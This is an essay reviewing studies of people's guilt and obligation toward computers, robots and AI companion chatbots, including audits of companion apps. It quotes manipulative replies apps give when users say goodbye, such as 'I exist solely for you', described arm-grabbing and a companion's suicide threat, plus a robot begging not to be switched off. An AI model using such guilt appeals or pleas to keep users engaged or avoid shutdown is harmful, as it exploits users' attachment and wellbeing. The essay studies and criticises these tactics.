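The daughter feels guilty because her father is alone in his quiet house. Suppose instead that a man talks every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant, and then ignores it for a week. As far as anyone can tell, nobody has been lonely, and he probably knows that. Yet some people in his position say they feel guilty, which is odd if they have let nobody down.

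A user who returns to a chatbot after time away might type "sorry" for several reasons. He may believe that the chatbot has feelings and that he hurt them, in which case his guilt is much like guilt towards a person, even if the belief is mistaken. He may not believe this but still feel a pang when he reads "I missed you", as people cry over characters in films. Or he may apologise out of habit, as people do when they bump into a table, and feel nothing.

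The reason matters if the chatbot then asks him for something. Habit might lead him to return a favour, but he could refuse with little discomfort. A pang of guilt gives him a reason to comply while it lasts. If he believes he has hurt someone, that belief could bother him for days after he closes the app.

Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people are polite to computers and return their favours out of overlearned habit, and that a belief in the computer's human qualities cannot explain the results. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people in the early experiments responded socially even when they explicitly denied that computers warranted it. So they didn't need to believe a computer had feelings to treat it socially. It is harder to tell whether they felt guilt or obligation, because researchers mostly recorded what people did or how they rated the machine.

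### Returning a computer's help

Clifford Nass explains in *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction* that he and his colleagues at Stanford took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the finding still held.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people apply the norm of reciprocity to computers. They had 76 people use a computer to search the web. Half got very useful information and half got mediocre information. Everyone could then help a computer by making as many colour comparisons on its screen as they liked, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human vision. Half stayed at the computer they had used for the search, and half moved to an identical one.

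Among people who had received useful information, those who stayed at the same computer did 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved to another did 5.9. Those who stayed also worked longer (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. The move itself can't fully explain the difference, because the advantage of staying depended on how useful the search had been. Among people who had received mediocre information, those who stayed did less accurate work than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

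The size of the effect is uncertain. The test statistic reported for the number of comparisons implies a d of about 4.7. A web search is unlikely to have had an effect that large, so the statistic is probably a misprint and the averages are a better guide.

It is also unclear whether people felt they owed the computer anything. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues note in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (2012) that participants in this research did not explicitly report feeling beholden. Those who stayed with the helpful computer were in a better mood, which may have led them to continue. They may also have thought it more worthwhile to improve a machine that had already been useful. Goei's students likewise returned favours with little sign that they did so out of obligation.

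Later attempts had mixed results. Nass reports that when the team repeated the experiment in Japan, people's attitudes were the same but their behaviour did not differ between the two computers. He suggested that people in a collectivist culture might treat computers of the same brand as a group, and so think the second machine deserved as much help as the first. This is possible, but the lecture slides describing the Japanese study give no statistics.

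Gerritsen and colleagues tried a partial replication with 61 students in Utah, all of whom stayed at one computer. The computer gave some students relevant facts for a quiz about surviving in a desert and a final score of 47 out of 50. It gave the others irrelevant facts and a score of 13. The students then ranked colours for the computer, and those it had helped did not do significantly more rankings than the others. However, the researchers had excluded seven students who did far more rankings than anyone else. If most of the seven had used the helpful computer, excluding them would have hidden an effect. With only 54 students left, the study could also reliably detect only a large effect.

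The best replication tested whether people are polite to computers. In 1994, Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer tutor more favourably when they answered questions about it on the same computer than on a different one, as if to spare its feelings. The average ratings were 5.6 and 4.5, with ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7 (d = −0.03).

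Heyselaar proposes that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. If so, people may stop treating chatbots socially as they get used to them. But a chatbot gives people much more to respond to than a desktop computer that displays plain text and never calls itself "I". Heyselaar also acknowledges that people today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite to both machines. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that people automatically treat every computer as a person, but weaker evidence about reciprocity or chatbots.

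People may also share personal information with a computer that has shared something first. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange affected how likely consumers were to reveal intimate information to a computer. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews more recent studies, which found that people disclose more to chatbots that disclose first, though the benefits depended on whether the disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate. An irrelevant disclosure would also create a debt, so people may be taking the chatbot's disclosure as a cue to what kind of conversation they are having, rather than feeling obliged to return it. Someone who hears a stranger on a train talk about a divorce may mention their own without feeling that they have to.

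### A robot that asked to stay on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) came closer to an experiment on guilt. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's replies from a script, which included jokes and personal stories for half the participants and kept to the task for the rest.

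Afterwards a voice over a loudspeaker told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot then said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The effect is large (r of about .38), although 70% of those who heard the plea still switched the robot off.

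The researchers asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Pity was a much more common reason than guilt. Eight felt sorry for the robot, and six did not want to act against its will. One of them wrote that he "would have felt guilty" otherwise, which is anticipated guilt. Others thought they had a free choice, were curious about what would happen next, or worried about doing something wrong with the equipment.

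But anyone who felt guilty was more likely to be among the 30 people who switched the robot off despite its plea, and Horstmann and colleagues did not report why these people switched it off. People who had heard the friendly script liked the robot more, and those who liked it more were tenser afterwards, but the script did not make people significantly more likely to leave the robot on. People spent only ten minutes with the robot, however, and so few left it on that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

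People also hesitated longest when the plea followed the impersonal script, about 14 seconds compared with six after the friendly one. If hesitation were a sign of guilt, we would expect people to hesitate longer after the friendly script. Horstmann and colleagues think these people were confused because a machine that had just been reading out instructions was suddenly begging.

Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the learner. Participants seemed uncomfortable and showed compassion, but all of them gave the robot the maximum shock, whereas 40% did in the comparable version with a human learner. An experimenter was urging them on, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do alone at home. But it suggests that feeling bad for a machine influences people less than feeling bad for a person does.

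### Feeling sorry for a chatbot

Fewer experiments have used chatbots based on large language models, such as ChatGPT. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, made clear to 244 people that a chatbot was not human, then had them label pictures together with it. The chatbot labelled the first 12 pictures correctly and the last eight wrongly. In a conversation afterwards, it apologised and blamed poor cooling, dust and long working hours. GPT-4 wrote a few of the replies, and the rest came from a fixed script.

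For some participants the script was full of sadness and self-blame, while for others it gave the same causes factually. The table shows the results on four measures. The comfort figures are converted back from the researchers' logarithms.

| | Emotional script | Factual script | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot seemed to have a mind and feelings (1 to 7) | 4.14 | 2.70 | 1.1 |
| Sympathy for the chatbot (1 to 7) | 4.77 | 3.26 | 1.0 |
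| Comfort offered in the conversation (1 to 9) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Willingness to help the chatbot (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.76 | 0.3 |

The script had a much larger effect on what people thought and felt than on what they did or were willing to do, a pattern that also appears in research on guilt appeals. Comfort scores from 1 to 3 were for messages with no emotional support, so most people offered little comfort even in response to the emotional script.

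In the first row, participants were on average close to neutral, after a few minutes of emotional text, about whether the chatbot showed a mind, desires and emotions. This complicates the puzzle about guilt, which assumes that people who know they are talking to software are sure it has no feelings. Some participants may have been describing how the chatbot seemed rather than what they believed. Still, a person who is unsure whether a chatbot has feelings can worry about hurting it while knowing that it is software.

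Li and colleagues measured empathy, not guilt. The chatbot had made the mistakes, so participants had nothing to make up for. An experiment on guilt would make participants feel responsible for harm, for example by leading them to believe they had erased the chatbot's memory, and then have the chatbot ask them for a favour. Telling half of them that an engineer had restored the memory would help to separate concern about harm from habitual politeness, because the politeness should continue even when participants believe the harm has been undone.

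Direct measures of guilt towards chatbots are rare. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) included questions about guilt at ending a chat, which differs from guilt at refusing a favour. Measures of indebtedness are even rarer. Heyselaar mentions a study of reciprocity towards Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that found a social response, but people can return a favour without feeling indebted.

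Other evidence suggests that people treat machines less considerately than they treat each other. In *One size fits all*, participants completed a task that measures how considerate people are of others, and they were less considerate of robots than of humans even after researchers adapted the task to suit robots. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites findings that people become less polite to AI over the course of an interaction, and that this happens faster than it does with other people. This fits the idea that people are polite at first out of habit and stop when nothing bad happens, whereas guilt would give them more reason to stay polite.

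### Users who feel responsible for their companions

None of these experiments lasted long enough for people to form a relationship with a machine, and the clearest reports of guilt come from people in such relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Laestadius and colleagues on Replika, a popular companion app. Its users often reported feeling they had to attend to their companions' needs and emotions, whether the chatbot had stated these or the users had imagined them. On Reddit's Replika forum, some described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting an account or leaving it idle.

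Knox and colleagues also quote a user who wrote about this around 2022. The user knew that the companion was a program "set to react and respond" in realistic ways, but had begun to worry about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it. They felt they had been "negligent" in creating something whose existence depended on them, and said they cared about it whether or not it was sentient. They had not spoken to it for about a day since having this thought, because they found it hard to face. Their guilt led them to avoid the companion, at least for that day, as people sometimes avoid a helper they can't repay.

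This user's worry resembled that of someone who has taken on a responsibility without thinking it through and isn't sure how much it matters. The user wasn't acting out of habit and wasn't convinced that the companion was conscious. So people can feel guilty towards a chatbot that they think might need them, even if they haven't decided whether it has feelings.

It is hard to say how common such feelings are. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They identified ten roles for the companions, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher. Some kind of support featured in 73% of the interactions. Users described emotional manipulation, distress and strong attachment with soulmates. Coaches brought practical benefits, but a quarter of the interactions with them showed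 signs of disruption to the user's life.

This study is large, but it wasn't designed to count guilt. Agarwal and colleagues inferred harms and signs of addiction from what people wrote, and none of their six signs of addiction is guilt or a sense of duty. A user who couldn't bear to delete a companion might count as unable to quit, whether they feared missing it or letting it down. Users' own words can also be ambiguous. One user wrote that they felt anxious away from their AI boyfriend, but that during their chats "I feel bad because they're fake". That could be sadness, embarrassment or guilt about wasted time, but it is not guilt about having hurt the boyfriend.

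The sample also makes strong feelings look more common than they are. People who try a companion app and get bored rarely join a forum about it. More than 60% of the posts came from the Replika community, and for the largest community, which discusses Character.AI, the researchers used only popular posts. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and their ratings of intimacy and likeability fell with each conversation. Both findings can be true if most people lose interest and those who don't are the ones who post.

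Some people form relationships with general-purpose chatbots instead. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 people with AI companions, 43 survey responses, and 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community about AI boyfriends. People had very different views of their companion's agency and sense of self, and these views shaped how they treated it, including whether they felt they had to be respectful. This suggests that belief matters more in lasting relationships than it did in the early experiments, since a habit of politeness should not depend on what a person believes about the chatbot. But the way people treat a companion could also shape their beliefs about it, because someone who has been considerate to it for a year has a reason to decide that it deserves consideration.

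Lee and colleagues' survey could have tested this, because it originally included questions about how humanlike people thought their companions were. The researchers removed those questions in two of the Reddit communities after concerns that they implied AI consciousness. They also recruited only people who had been in a close relationship with a chatbot for at least two months, and 11 of the 13 interviewees were women. The study gives a good picture of how people in these relationships think, but it can't show how many users feel obligated, or whether they would feel the same about a companion that never expressed a need.

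### Attachment and caregiving

In a May 2026 working paper, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School draws on attachment theory, the study of the bonds through which people seek and give care, to suggest why people might feel responsible for a chatbot. People who are attached to someone want to stay close to that person, feel distress when the person is unavailable, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from the relationship to manage on their own. The HBS AI Institute summarises the argument in *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*.

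De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment. In a study of 14 Replika users, for example, people fitted the chatbot into routines such as lunch or bedtime. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below the people in their lives. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, reliably affirming and unlikely to reject anyone.

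Attachment alone doesn't explain guilt. If a companion app stops working for a day, an attached user may be anxious, as a child is when a parent is late, because they have lost something they need. This anxiety differs from guilt because the user hasn't let the app down, just as the child hasn't let the parent down.

De Freitas also proposes that people become caregivers to their companion chatbots, because the chatbots behave as if they had emotions and inner lives, and users can start to feel responsible for those emotions. Caregivers have reason to feel guilty when they fail someone, as a parent does after turning up late for a child. People also expect to respond to each other's needs in a communal relationship. Attachment gives users a reason to return to the chatbot when they want comfort, and caregiving adds a reason to return even when they would rather do something else.

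The evidence for caregiving is thinner than the evidence for attachment. All four signs concern what the user gets from the companion, and there is no comparable list for what the user gives. Agarwal and colleagues' figure of 73% for support does not separate the two, because their definition covers aid in either direction. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, users kept biographies of their companions, corrected details that the chatbots had forgotten and copied out old conversations. This work might be care, but users might equally have done it for their own sake, as people do when they back up their photographs.

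The Replika user who worried about the companion's future is a clearer case of obligation. They were trying to make sure it would be all right after they were gone, when they could get nothing more from it. Attachment would not explain that, because attachment concerns the comfort a person receives. However, this evidence is a single post, which Knox and colleagues shortened for their paper.

People can apparently feel like caregivers without getting much comfort in return. The Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular with children in the 1990s, could not hold a conversation or console anyone. But it had needs, and it died if its owner neglected them, which upset many children. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and left if the child looked after them well. Knox and colleagues suggest that a similar ending might make it less distressing for people to stop using an AI companion.

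## AI companions that use guilt when users say goodbye

When a user says goodbye, some AI companions reply that they need the user or have one more thing to tell them. De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps to find out how common such replies are, then ran three experiments on how people respond to them.

A goodbye clearly shows that a user wants to leave, but people can also just close the app. To find out how often they say goodbye, the researchers searched conversations with three chatbots for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg" (got to go). They found at least one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with each of two newer ones. The rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. This may be true, but they searched whole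 conversations, and longer ones contain more words that could match.

### Six kinds of reply

In the audit, the language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out." The researchers repeated this 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers then classified the replies.

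Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 374 (37.4%) were judged emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, gave no manipulative replies. One draft's abstract gives an overall rate of 43%, but the counts for the separate apps add up to 374, or 37.4%. The revised abstract in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) gives the rate as "over one-third".

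The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?", followed by a complaint that the two had only just begun to get acquainted | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
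| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get ..." | 20% |
| Fear of missing out (a curiosity hook) | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm and tells them they are not going | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

Emotional neglect is the clearest guilt appeal, because these replies tell users that leaving will hurt someone and that they can prevent this by staying. The five apps answered 79 goodbyes this way, about 8% of the total. Premature exit replies, such as "You're leaving already?", might also make someone feel guilty. If they count as guilt appeals too, about half of the manipulative replies used guilt.

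The most common tactic may partly reflect the audit's design. The simulated user left after only four exchanges, and a person might also say "You're leaving already?" to someone who did that. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and on some of these apps users write the characters themselves. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to a goodbye whatever the company intends. The audit is good evidence of the replies people receive, but De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training or something else.

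### What people did after saying goodbye

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had built to resemble a companion app. A pop-up then told them to say goodbye using one of three ready-made messages. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to six groups. Jessie answered one group with a friendly goodbye and each of the other five with a different tactic from the table. The experiment did not include the tactic of ignoring the goodbye.

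Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or carry on for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them 17 cents for each extra minute but did not tell them in advance, so that nobody would stay for the money. The researchers also classified the replies of about 50 people in each of the five manipulative groups, chosen from those who had sent Jessie at least one more message.

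| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after goodbye (average) | Seconds spent (average) | Polite, among those who wrote back | Negative, among those who wrote back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | Not classified | Not classified |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 54% | 21% |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 55% | 6% |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 39% | 11% |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 44% | 33% |
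| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 22% | 4% |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly goodbye did. Harvard University's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement after the goodbye rose as much as 14-fold, with the largest increase coming from the curiosity hook. That figure looks large partly because people who received a friendly goodbye sent almost nothing. The guilt line added 0.7 messages and 26 seconds.

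The guilt line's effect on the number of messages (d = 0.43) measures something very different from the average effect of guilt appeals on behaviour that Peng and colleagues found, which was much smaller (0.16). Peng and colleagues' outcomes included actions that a message had asked for, whereas this experiment counted every message, even refusals such as "You can't stop me". Jessie had asked people not to leave, and about three-quarters of those whose replies the researchers classified said again that they were leaving.

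The friendly goodbye also gave people nothing to answer, while the other replies contained a question, a plea, an unfinished thought or, in the restraint group, a refusal to let them go. People who received the hook had to write back to hear the "one more thing". A comparison group that received an unemotional question, such as whether they had enjoyed the chat, would have separated the effect of emotional pressure from that of ordinary turn-taking.

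### Anger and curiosity, but not guilt

After the conversation, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Three questions measured guilt: whether people felt remorse or regret about trying to end the conversation, whether they felt guilty about it, and whether they felt like apologising to the chatbot. Other questions measured anger, curiosity and enjoyment. The researchers then estimated how much of each tactic's effect was due to each feeling.

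Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects, including the effect of "I exist solely for you". Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in all five groups, but not the extra time, presumably because angry replies, such as one person's "Are you threatening me?", were brief.

Anger could increase engagement in this experiment because arguing with the chatbot counted as engagement. People who feel pressured usually resist, and *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) found this pattern when it measured willingness to follow advice. Its 158 participants imagined making choices such as ordering a burger and chips, and a chatbot then advised them against those choices. Blunt instructions caused more reactance than polite suggestions and left people less willing to follow the advice.

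The result for guilt is a problem for the idea that companions gain influence by making users feel guilty, but it has several possible explanations. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter, because it usually arises in close relationships and their participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The experiment also gave people an excuse to leave, since a pop-up had told them to say goodbye. Chilenski suggested that people feel little guilt about harm an experimenter tells them to cause, and the same may apply to leaving a chatbot when told to.

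Guilt could also have failed to explain the effect either because the line didn't make people feel guilty or because feeling guilty didn't make them stay. The second possibility would be worse for the theory, because it would mean that guilt has little influence even when a chatbot causes it.

The timing of the questions adds some doubt. People who had spent a minute reassuring Jessie might have relieved their guilt before anyone asked about it. Some may also not have wanted to admit feeling guilty about software. The timing also weakens the evidence for anger, because people who had just argued with a chatbot may remember being angrier than they were when they first read its reply.

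### Politeness as a weak obligation

None of the four feelings explains why people spent an extra 26 seconds in the conversation after the guilt line. Anger didn't affect how long they stayed, and guilt and enjoyment had no detectable effect. The line also seems to have made people less curious, which would have led them to leave sooner. Something else must have kept them there, possibly politeness.

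Of the people who replied to the guilt line, 54% were polite. Participants often softened their language as if they did not want to offend the chatbot. After Jessie had pleaded several times, one participant told it that it had "been more than enough" and wished it well while still trying to leave.

This may be a weak form of obligation that the guilt questions missed. Someone can feel it's rude to ignore a plea without feeling any remorse about leaving. The only question that came close was whether people felt like apologising, but someone can reply kindly without thinking they have anything to apologise for. The researchers also didn't ask whether people felt they owed Jessie anything after 15 minutes of friendly attention.

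However, "You're leaving already?", which expressed no need, drew just as many polite replies (55%). If people were polite because the chatbot seemed to depend on them, politeness should have been more common after the guilt line. Even after Jessie described grabbing them by the arm, 44% of those who wrote back were polite, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening. Their politeness looks more like ordinary goodbye etiquette, which Nass and Moon would attribute to habit. The researchers didn't classify any replies to the friendly goodbye, so there is no way to know how polite people are when a chatbot doesn't try to keep them from leaving.

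Users' politeness can still help an app keep them, because each courteous reply gives the chatbot another chance to object to their leaving. But feeling obliged to reply to a chatbot is much weaker than feeling obliged to do it a favour, and Jessie never asked for anything that took more than a few minutes.

Participants were polite even though they knew they were talking to an AI. This matters for regulation because most American state bills on chatbot safety focus on transparency, including reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, and do not address manipulative design (Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*). Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that nearly all users already know they aren't talking to a human, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

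### How much people dislike each tactic

People who resent being kept on an app for another minute may stop using it altogether. To study this, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 other people to imagine using a companion app made by a fictional company. Each read a goodbye and one reply to it, then rated several statements from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages.

| Chatbot's reply | Would consider quitting | Would criticise the app to others | Company deserves to be sued |
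|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Curiosity hook | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 37 |

Of the five tactics, the guilt line gained the least extra engagement and provoked the second most backlash, after the description of grabbing the user's arm. The curiosity hook gained almost five times as many extra messages and did not make people more likely to consider quitting. These figures give a company that wants to keep people talking little reason to use guilt. Yet emotional neglect appeared more often than the hook in the audit, which suggests that nobody had carefully tuned these replies to keep users talking with the least backlash.

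The two groups in this comparison were in different situations. Those who considered quitting had read two lines of text about an app they didn't use, while those who stayed had just talked to Jessie for 15 minutes. The guilt line might seem less strange to someone who has grown fond of a chatbot. The first group also reported what they intended to do, and their average of 46 after a neutral goodbye suggests that many weren't keen on such an app to begin with.

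Some participants in the main experiment complained without being asked. One posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others described theirs as "clingy", "whiny" or "possessive". One person wrote that the reply reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left her.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses the hook. The backlash study only partly supports this. Readers rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so they apparently noticed something but did not hold it against the company. The neutral goodbye, "Okay. That's all for now", was rather curt. If it put some readers off, the comparison would make the hook look more harmless than it is.

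Recognising the manipulation may give people some protection from it. In a summary of the revised paper from April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues report that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the chat if they perceived a manipulative intent, an effect they call a "cognitive defense". But Hibbert and colleagues found that, after accounting for guilt, donors who saw a charity's advert as manipulative were more willing to give. The donors had a hungry child to think about, whereas someone who recognises the manipulation has less reason to expect the chatbot to say anything interesting.

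### Fifteen minutes and four weeks

If guilt depends on closeness, guilt lines should work better on people who have known a chatbot for longer. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,160 people talk to the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The extra ten minutes made no difference to how long they stayed afterwards.

This is weak evidence about guilt, because the researchers tested only the curiosity hook and a friendly goodbye. People can be curious about a stranger's unfinished remark, so there was little reason to expect the hook to need a relationship. The researchers accept that much longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen tactics based on guilt or obligation.

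Even 15 minutes is very short compared with some users' relationships with their companions. According to Harvard University, De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The participants in these experiments had no history with the chatbot, talked to it once because the researchers paid them, and said goodbye when a pop-up told them to. Most of them probably wanted to finish the task. No one could stay longer than ten minutes, so the experiments can't show whether guilt brings people back the next day or stops them from cancelling a subscription.

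Longer studies suggest that people find it harder to part from a chatbot over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the language model's manner, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each week, people rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, on a 100-point scale. Those with a warmer chatbot were about 6 points sadder, and sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

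People found the warmer chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed. So they could enjoy the conversations less and still be sadder when the conversations ended, which a single session would not show. However, these ratings measured sadness, not guilt, and Kirk and colleagues did not have their chatbots beg anyone to stay. They also found that attachment was strongest when the chatbot sounded moderately eager for a relationship, and weaker when it sounded extremely eager. This fits the poor results for the guilt line, which is near that extreme.

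### Later audits and users' own accounts

An independent audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), found similar replies when a user threatened to leave for good. In November 2025, the researchers tested five companion apps, of which only Replika had been in the earlier audit. They told a character on each app that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's character answered "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's asked why they would do that, and Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Paradot replied with only a picture of its character looking blank.

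These are single messages, as Rauh and colleagues point out, so they can't confirm the 37.4% rate. They do show that the behaviour is not limited to the first six apps or to brief goodbyes. The researchers also found that characters claimed a close connection with the user very soon after meeting them. This gave the characters a pretext for seeming hurt later, even though the user had hardly spoken to them.

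The best evidence so far of the effects on people in lasting relationships comes from interviews. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and most of them shared parts of their conversations. Interviewees reported that their companions often expressed needs and that they felt obliged to look after the companions. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it or was only using it. She kept swearing that she loved it, but its replies still expressed doubt. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

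Chatbots also objected when interviewees tried to leave. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell "made me second-guess everything". Another tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI character, which told her it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person but was still frightened. Both relationships eventually ended, and the second woman said afterwards that she was scared to try an AI relationship again.

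Interviews can't show how common these experiences are or whether the pleas caused anyone to stay. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted about their companions, and those people may be unusually attached. Still, the interviewees described a sense of obligation that hardly appeared in the experiments. They had talked to their companions for at least a month, some for more than a year, and one woman kept reassuring hers, which takes more effort than one polite goodbye.

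One woman said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued, and that she had to work to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages a day, and arguments used them up quickly, so making peace could mean paying for more.

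## Why a relationship might give a conversational AI leverage through guilt

Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year may feel guilty about neglecting it. If so, the chatbot could influence them through guilt, even if nobody designed it to. This argument has five premises, all of which must be true of the same person.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Users come to treat the AI as a party to a relationship | Strong for users of companion apps, weak for users of general assistants |
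| 2. They then feel that they can fail or hurt it | Good evidence that some do, little evidence of how many |
| 3. This guilt is stronger than a stranger's message could cause | Weak |
| 4. Guilt changes what people do | Good for guilt between people, poor for guilt towards chatbots |
| 5. Noticing the tactic doesn't cancel its effect | Mixed |

### From a relationship to guilt

People who treat an AI as a friend or partner are easy to find. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people recruited through Chinese social media, of whom 35 described the AI as a romantic partner and 17 as a friend. The researchers sought people with emotional ties to an AI, so these numbers are weak evidence about users in general.

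*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey of Replika users about how they would feel if they lost their companion. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology they were asked about, and the only thing they expected to mourn more was a pet. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed than they would be about losing the other technologies, so liking the product doesn't fully explain the difference.

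Many users know they are talking to software, but some still attribute intentions to it, as *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study sent his AI companion photos of the terrible meals he got at work, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said he knew it was virtual, but he was deeply moved.

Some users also feel they have let a chatbot down. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a woman told her chatbot, "You saved me and helped keep me alive", and later said she felt "really guilty" about not spending more time with it. She seemed to feel both guilty and indebted, much like the brother whose sister drove him to hospital.

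It is harder to say how common this is. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people, and only five fell under a theme that covered guilt about neglecting the AI and anger during disagreements. The interviews didn't focus on guilt, so five may be an undercount. But when the researchers turned the interviews into a questionnaire and tested it on 673 users, they found four dimensions of bonding, which included anxiety about losing the AI but not guilt. People in these relationships may more often need the AI than feel responsible for it.

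Some people who say they feel guilty about a chatbot are probably using the word loosely, as they do about skipping the gym. But the woman whose chatbot had helped keep her alive was apologising to the chatbot itself for having failed it.

### Whether the guilt is strong enough to matter

The weakest premise is that guilt towards a familiar chatbot is stronger than any guilt a stranger's message could cause. This might be true if, as De Freitas proposes, users become caregivers to the chatbot as well as getting attached to it. He predicts that pleas to stay would work better on people who are more attached, for example through repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure. The experiments on goodbyes can't confirm this, since they tested guilt only on people who had known the chatbot for 15 minutes.

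Research on people gives mixed support to the idea that a relationship creates leverage through guilt. People expect to feel guiltier about refusing someone close to them, but written appeals about someone close worked barely better than appeals about strangers.

Even a very attached user might feel less guilt towards a chatbot than towards the child in a famine appeal, because only the child is hungry. But thousands of people see the same appeal and each can leave the others to help, while a companion chatbot may appear to its user to talk to no one else. Finding out which difference matters more would take an experiment. Researchers could give new users a companion with or without a memory of past conversations, wait several months, and then compare how guilty each group felt about a plea from the companion with how guilty they felt about a charity's appeal.

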